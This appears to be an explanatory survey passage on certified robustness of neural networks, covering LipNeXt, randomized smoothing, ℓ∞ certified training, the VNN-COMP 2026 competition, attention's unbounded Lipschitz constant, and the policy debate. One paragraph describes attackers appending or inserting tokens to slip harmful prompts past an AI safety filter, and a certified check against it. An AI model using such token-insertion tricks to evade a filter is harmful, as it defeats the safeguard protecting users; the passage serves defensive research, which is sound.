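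LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Earlier methods were slow because they rebuilt these matrices from other parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead updates each matrix directly, keeping it orthogonal. Each update is small enough to approximate with a few matrix multiplications, and a more exact calculation after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error.

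Hu and colleagues also dropped convolutions, the filters that most image networks use to combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that, if the picture wraps around at its edges, a filter on one channel preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just shifts the picture. A filter that averages neighbours would turn alternating stripes of 1 and −1 into a uniform 0, the same output as for a blank picture. Shrinking distances in this way can also shrink margins, and with them the certified radius. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its features by one position and mixes the features with the orthogonal matrices.

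The table compares its results with those given in the same paper for the best earlier Lipschitz networks. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data | ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% | 54.5% |
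| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 14.2% |

The ImageNet rows come from two networks, each trained for its own radius. Hu and colleagues claim a gain of three points at the smaller radius, but they compare against a network trained without artificially generated images. An earlier network trained with such images is only half a point behind and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The gain at radius 1 is much larger, although the earlier network in that row had only 51 million parameters.

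Larger networks improve certified accuracy only with enough training data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. All three CIFAR results in the table come from networks trained with generated images. On 400 ImageNet classes, quadrupling network width raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with a gain at every step.

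### Smoothing with a denoiser

Randomized smoothing still does better on ImageNet at large radii. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of 500 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 57%. The largest LipNeXt network's certified accuracy is almost 15 points lower, a gap well beyond the sampling error. However, LipNeXt's certificates are exact, while those from smoothing have a small chance of being wrong.

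Smoothing originally required a classifier trained on noisy images. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao, 2025) describes a later version by Carlini and colleagues that needs no additional training. It cleans each noisy copy of the image with a ready-made diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, and then classifies the result with an ordinary image classifier.

The smoothing theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as one. Delattre and Cao list this method as the state of the art for certified accuracy on ImageNet. It needs 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies per image, and each copy now has to pass through two large networks. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test smoothing on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images because of the time it takes.

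### ℓ∞ certificates and the stalled benchmark

Progress against ℓ∞ changes has been uneven. The strongest recent methods train on a mixture of the loss on images altered by an attack, which tends to underestimate the worst-case loss, and an interval bound, which overestimates it. Training this way does not guarantee robustness, but the certificates are sound because a verifier checks the finished network.

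*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which adds a teacher to the training: a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. The new network learns to give altered images the probabilities that the teacher gives to the originals. AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy in every row of the table except the fourth, where SortNet, a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, scores higher.

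| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Best certified accuracy | Plain interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% | 98.26% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% | 93.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84% | 40.39% | 35.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1/255 | 40.06% | 28.19% | 19.82% |

At the smaller CIFAR-10 radius, the newer methods have raised certified accuracy nine points above that of plain interval training, which is the 2018 approach with better tuning. At 8/255, the gain from AD-CERT is only half a point, to 35.84%. The best adversarially trained networks are about 74% accurate under attack at that radius.

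Loose proofs explain very little of this gap, because the network itself is fragile. AutoAttack leaves the AD-CERT network at 36.69% accuracy, less than a point above its certified accuracy, so less than 1% of images remain unresolved. Its teacher is 42% accurate under attack, but the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Making the network certifiable lowered clean accuracy from 73.55% to 53.69%.

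The MNIST result at 0.3 has a different problem: a digit's true label can change within that radius. Tramèr and colleagues changed it for 21% of the digits they sampled. If their sample was typical, at least 15% of all digits are certified for the correct label even though a change inside the certified box can turn them into another digit.

### What the verification competition checks

Training papers report on networks built to be easy to certify. An annual competition tests verifiers on a wider range of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,618 problems, each with a time limit, on 553 networks. Many concern image classifiers, but others involve aircraft collision avoidance, malware detection, power grids and controllers.

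The largest network is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs. It appears in 18 problems, with an average time limit of 20 minutes per problem. The benchmark for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, uses two much smaller networks with about 70,000 parameters each. The tools may not be able to verify every network included, since proposers choose some problems because they are hard.

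Thirteen tools took part. α,β-CROWN came first, and Le and Cao report that it had also won every year from 2021 to 2025. It uses graphics processors to compute linear bounds, and when the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases. The tool vibecheck came second. Its developers made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Guessing therefore gains points on average only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right. But the organisers usually don't know the correct answer. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce a working counterexample. If a tool wrongly declares a network safe and no rival finds a counterexample, it still earns full points. One entrant, SobolBox, declares networks safe on the basis of a search, and its developer calls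 those verdicts unsound.

Rounding adds another difficulty. The three-pixel classifier from the first section is safe up to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06. Suppose tools must check a radius of 0.0599 and the judges tolerate input errors of 0.0002. One tool could correctly prove safety while another submitted a change of 0.0601 that flips the label, and both would count as right. The 2026 rules therefore require every counterexample to lie exactly within the stated input limits. If the classifier's output on the counterexample misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

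### Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Most large language models and many image classifiers are transformers, and the Lipschitz method fails for them in their standard form. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector. Its attention layers replace each vector with a weighted average taken over all the tokens. Delattre and Cao write this as

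attention(X) = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d) X W_V,

where the rows of X are the token vectors, d is a scaling constant and the W matrices are learned. X appears twice inside the softmax, so the scores that determine the weights grow with the square of the input.

Three tokens are enough to show what goes wrong. Let each be a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and set d and all the learned weights to 1. Now move the first token from 0 to a tiny value t:

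1. At the start, the first token gives each of the three tokens a weight of 1/3, so its output is 0.
2. After the move, the weight on a rises by about ta/3 and the weight on −a falls by the same amount.
3. Together these shifts raise the output by about 2ta²/3. The first token's own change adds t/3.
4. The slope is therefore (2a² + 1)/3.

The slope is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10, and 6,667 for a = 100. It has no upper limit, so no Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, and a certificate cannot be computed by dividing the margin by a global constant.

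If the inputs have a limited range, as pixels do, the slope is also limited, but the limit may be enormous. Researchers have also designed attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant. According to Delattre and Cao, the bound for one such layer grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is about 6,900, ignoring constant factors. Multiplying the bounds of two such layers gives about 48 million, so the certified radius would be practically zero.

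Transformers can still get certificates in other ways. Smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it works with transformers, and the denoising method above uses one to classify the cleaned images. Verifiers can bound an attention layer's output near a given input, although the competition's vision transformer benchmark includes only very small models. LipNeXt uses ideas from transformers but replaces attention with shifts.

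For text, Delattre and Cao describe a method by Kumar and colleagues that needs no Lipschitz constant. It protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless. If an attacker can add up to d tokens at the end of a harmful prompt, the method checks the whole prompt and every version with the last 1 to d tokens removed, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original harmful prompt, so the attack succeeds only if the filter would have missed the original. This takes d + 1 checks. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the number of checks grows quickly, reaching about 167,000 for a prompt of 100 tokens with up to three insertions. Each extra check also adds a chance that the filter flags a harmless prompt by mistake.

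### Luck in training

Le and Cao question whether the reported gains in certified accuracy are real. Their ten MNIST networks differed only in the random seed, but the number of images certified out of 100 had standard deviations of 20 to 29, and the best network certified up to 83 more images than the worst. For ten networks that detect frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8, depending on the radius.

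Le and Cao then surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, including LipNeXt. The largest improvement in each ranged from 2 to almost 10 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the decision boundary away from the images or to make the network easy to verify. The experiment also used radii where certified accuracy falls steeply, so small differences between networks change the result a lot. Networks trained for certification may vary much less. Lucky random seeds are also unlikely to explain the steady rise in LipNeXt's certified accuracy across five network widths.

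Their warning is more convincing for small gains. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports two certified accuracies for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 35.84% and 35.60%, from separate comparisons with the same settings. The 0.24-point difference is almost as large as AD-CERT's 0.32-point lead over CC-DIST, its closest rival of the same type. CC-DIST had a reported certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, but the AD-CERT researchers got only 59.80% when they trained it with a different teacher.

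A designer could train several networks with different seeds and keep the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao object that this makes the seed one more setting to tune, and that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones. They tested this by splitting the 100 images into halves. On MNIST, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.97 or higher, so the choice would carry over well. On the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, perhaps partly because those networks differed less from one another, so there was less variation to predict.

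Each certificate is still valid, because it is a proof about one trained network, however lucky its training was. Variation between training runs matters to people who compare training methods, or who retrain a network and expect the same certified accuracy.

### Errors in the certifier

A fault in the certifying software is more serious because it can produce false certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) points out that the method of Leino and colleagues uses an efficient estimate of the Lipschitz constant during training that is not guaranteed to be sound.

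The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a test vector by the layer's matrix and its transpose, then measures how much the matrix stretches the result. The matrix can't stretch any vector by more than the layer's true constant, so the estimate approaches the constant from below. Certification needs an upper bound, because dividing the margin by too small a number gives too large a radius.

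Suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 4. Starting from the vector (0.01, 1), power iteration gives estimates of 1.17 after one round, 3.74 after two and 3.999 after three. A classifier uses the first output, 4x₁, as its score and changes its label when the score drops below zero. At x₁ = 0.5, the score is 2. A developer who stopped after one round would certify a radius of 2/1.17 ≈ 1.71, but lowering x₁ by slightly more than 0.5 changes the label.

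A poor estimate does little harm in training if the certificates come from a separate, sound calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* supplies one, written in Dafny, a language for writing programs and checking proofs that they meet their specifications. The program runs after training and computes a bound for each pair of classes only once, so it can use a slower method. To certify an input, it then only compares the gaps between the scores with the stored bounds.

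Rounding errors affect other verifiers too. Le and Cao cite a benchmark by Manino and colleagues that targets such errors, on which 3% of the tools' verdicts were wrong. The test problems were designed to cause mistakes, so ordinary use should produce fewer, but an attacker can look for such cases.

### Does proof end the contest?

Mangal and colleagues argue that certification can end the cycle of attack and defence. They examine three assumptions behind research on certified defences:

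1. Robust classifiers are worth having.
2. Attackers whose changes stay within a norm ball are worth defending against.
3. If certified defences are feasible, they end the contest with such attackers.

They defend all three and separate several meanings of "certified defence". The term can mean training on a worst-case loss, measuring certified accuracy on a test set, or checking each input while the classifier is in use and refusing to answer without a certificate. A test set gives only an average for similar inputs, so a user who wants protection for a particular input needs the check during use.

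Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A certificate measures the distance to the nearest change of label, whether or not the current label is correct. From this they prove that the existence of a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already attacked the input. They add that people who hear the word "guarantee" may drop other protections.

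The three-pixel picture shows that Cullen and colleagues are right about attacked inputs. It has the label A and a safe ℓ∞ radius of 0.06. An attacker who darkens the first and third pixels by 0.15 and brightens the second by 0.15 lowers the margin from 0.3 to −0.45. The label changes to B, which is wrong, yet the altered picture has a safe radius of 0.45/5 = 0.09, larger than the original's. Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates for attacked inputs may tend to be smaller, but point out that no theory guarantees it.

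The result changes if the attacker has a known limit. Wong and Kolter pointed out in 2017 that a certificate at radius ε means that an attacker who can change inputs by at most ε has not altered the label. With a limit of 0.15, the system would require a certificate at 0.15 and give no answer for the altered picture. Cullen and colleagues accept that the label can't change under such a limit. Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that certificates provide no security. A certificate can rule out a successful attack within the limit, even though it can't show whether an attack took place.

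This protection would also make the system refuse to answer on the original picture, whose safe radius is only 0.06. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best network in the table above would give a correct, certified answer on 40% of unaltered photographs and would either refuse or be wrong on the other 60%. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and certifiability needn't conflict in theory when classes are well separated. Present networks are far from showing this in practice, so the third assumption's condition, that certified defences are feasible, holds only for small radii or simple data.

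The third assumption also doesn't cover attackers who leave the ball. Gilmer and colleagues found that most realistic attackers can, for instance by cropping a film or choosing a different starting input. A proof rules out successful attacks within one perturbation set, so attackers will next look for a change outside that set or a fault in the certifier.

Cullen and colleagues also object that certificates can help attackers. Someone who knows that the picture is safe up to 0.06 can skip all smaller changes and search beyond that distance. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. This restriction hinders only attackers who are limited to sending queries, because an attacker who has the network's parameters can compute the certificate anyway. Most research on certification assumes an attacker who has the parameters.

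Neither side's theorems can settle whether certificates make people careless, because that is a question about behaviour. Both sides accept that a sound certificate guarantees that no attack within its radius can change the label, and neither treats it as proof that the label is correct. They also agree that practice lags behind research. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted", and Cullen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the literature didn't yet support using them in practice.

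### Use, standards and law

Slow certification is one obstacle to wider use. Brau and colleagues rule out complete verification for networks of any interesting size in systems that must respond quickly, and they consider even the faster relaxed methods too slow. Smoothing is also slow, so Lipschitz networks are the most practical choice for checking inputs as they arrive. Slower verifiers suit small networks that engineers can check once, before release. The competition includes such networks from aircraft maintenance and power grids, but these are test problems and don't show that finished products rely on certificates.

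The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, covers this kind of checking. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) when assessing the robustness of neural networks. A designer still has to choose the perturbation set and decide how many certificates are enough.

Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 15 will require these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers will have to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack. The article explicitly includes adversarial examples, meaning inputs designed to make a model err.

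Article 15 doesn't require a certificate. A provider could use certificates as evidence of prevention and treat inputs without one as suspicious. But the article specifies no norm or radius to limit how much an attacker may change an input. A provider who relies on a certificate would therefore need to explain why the certificate's perturbation set covers the attacks the system is likely to face, and what protects the system against the others.
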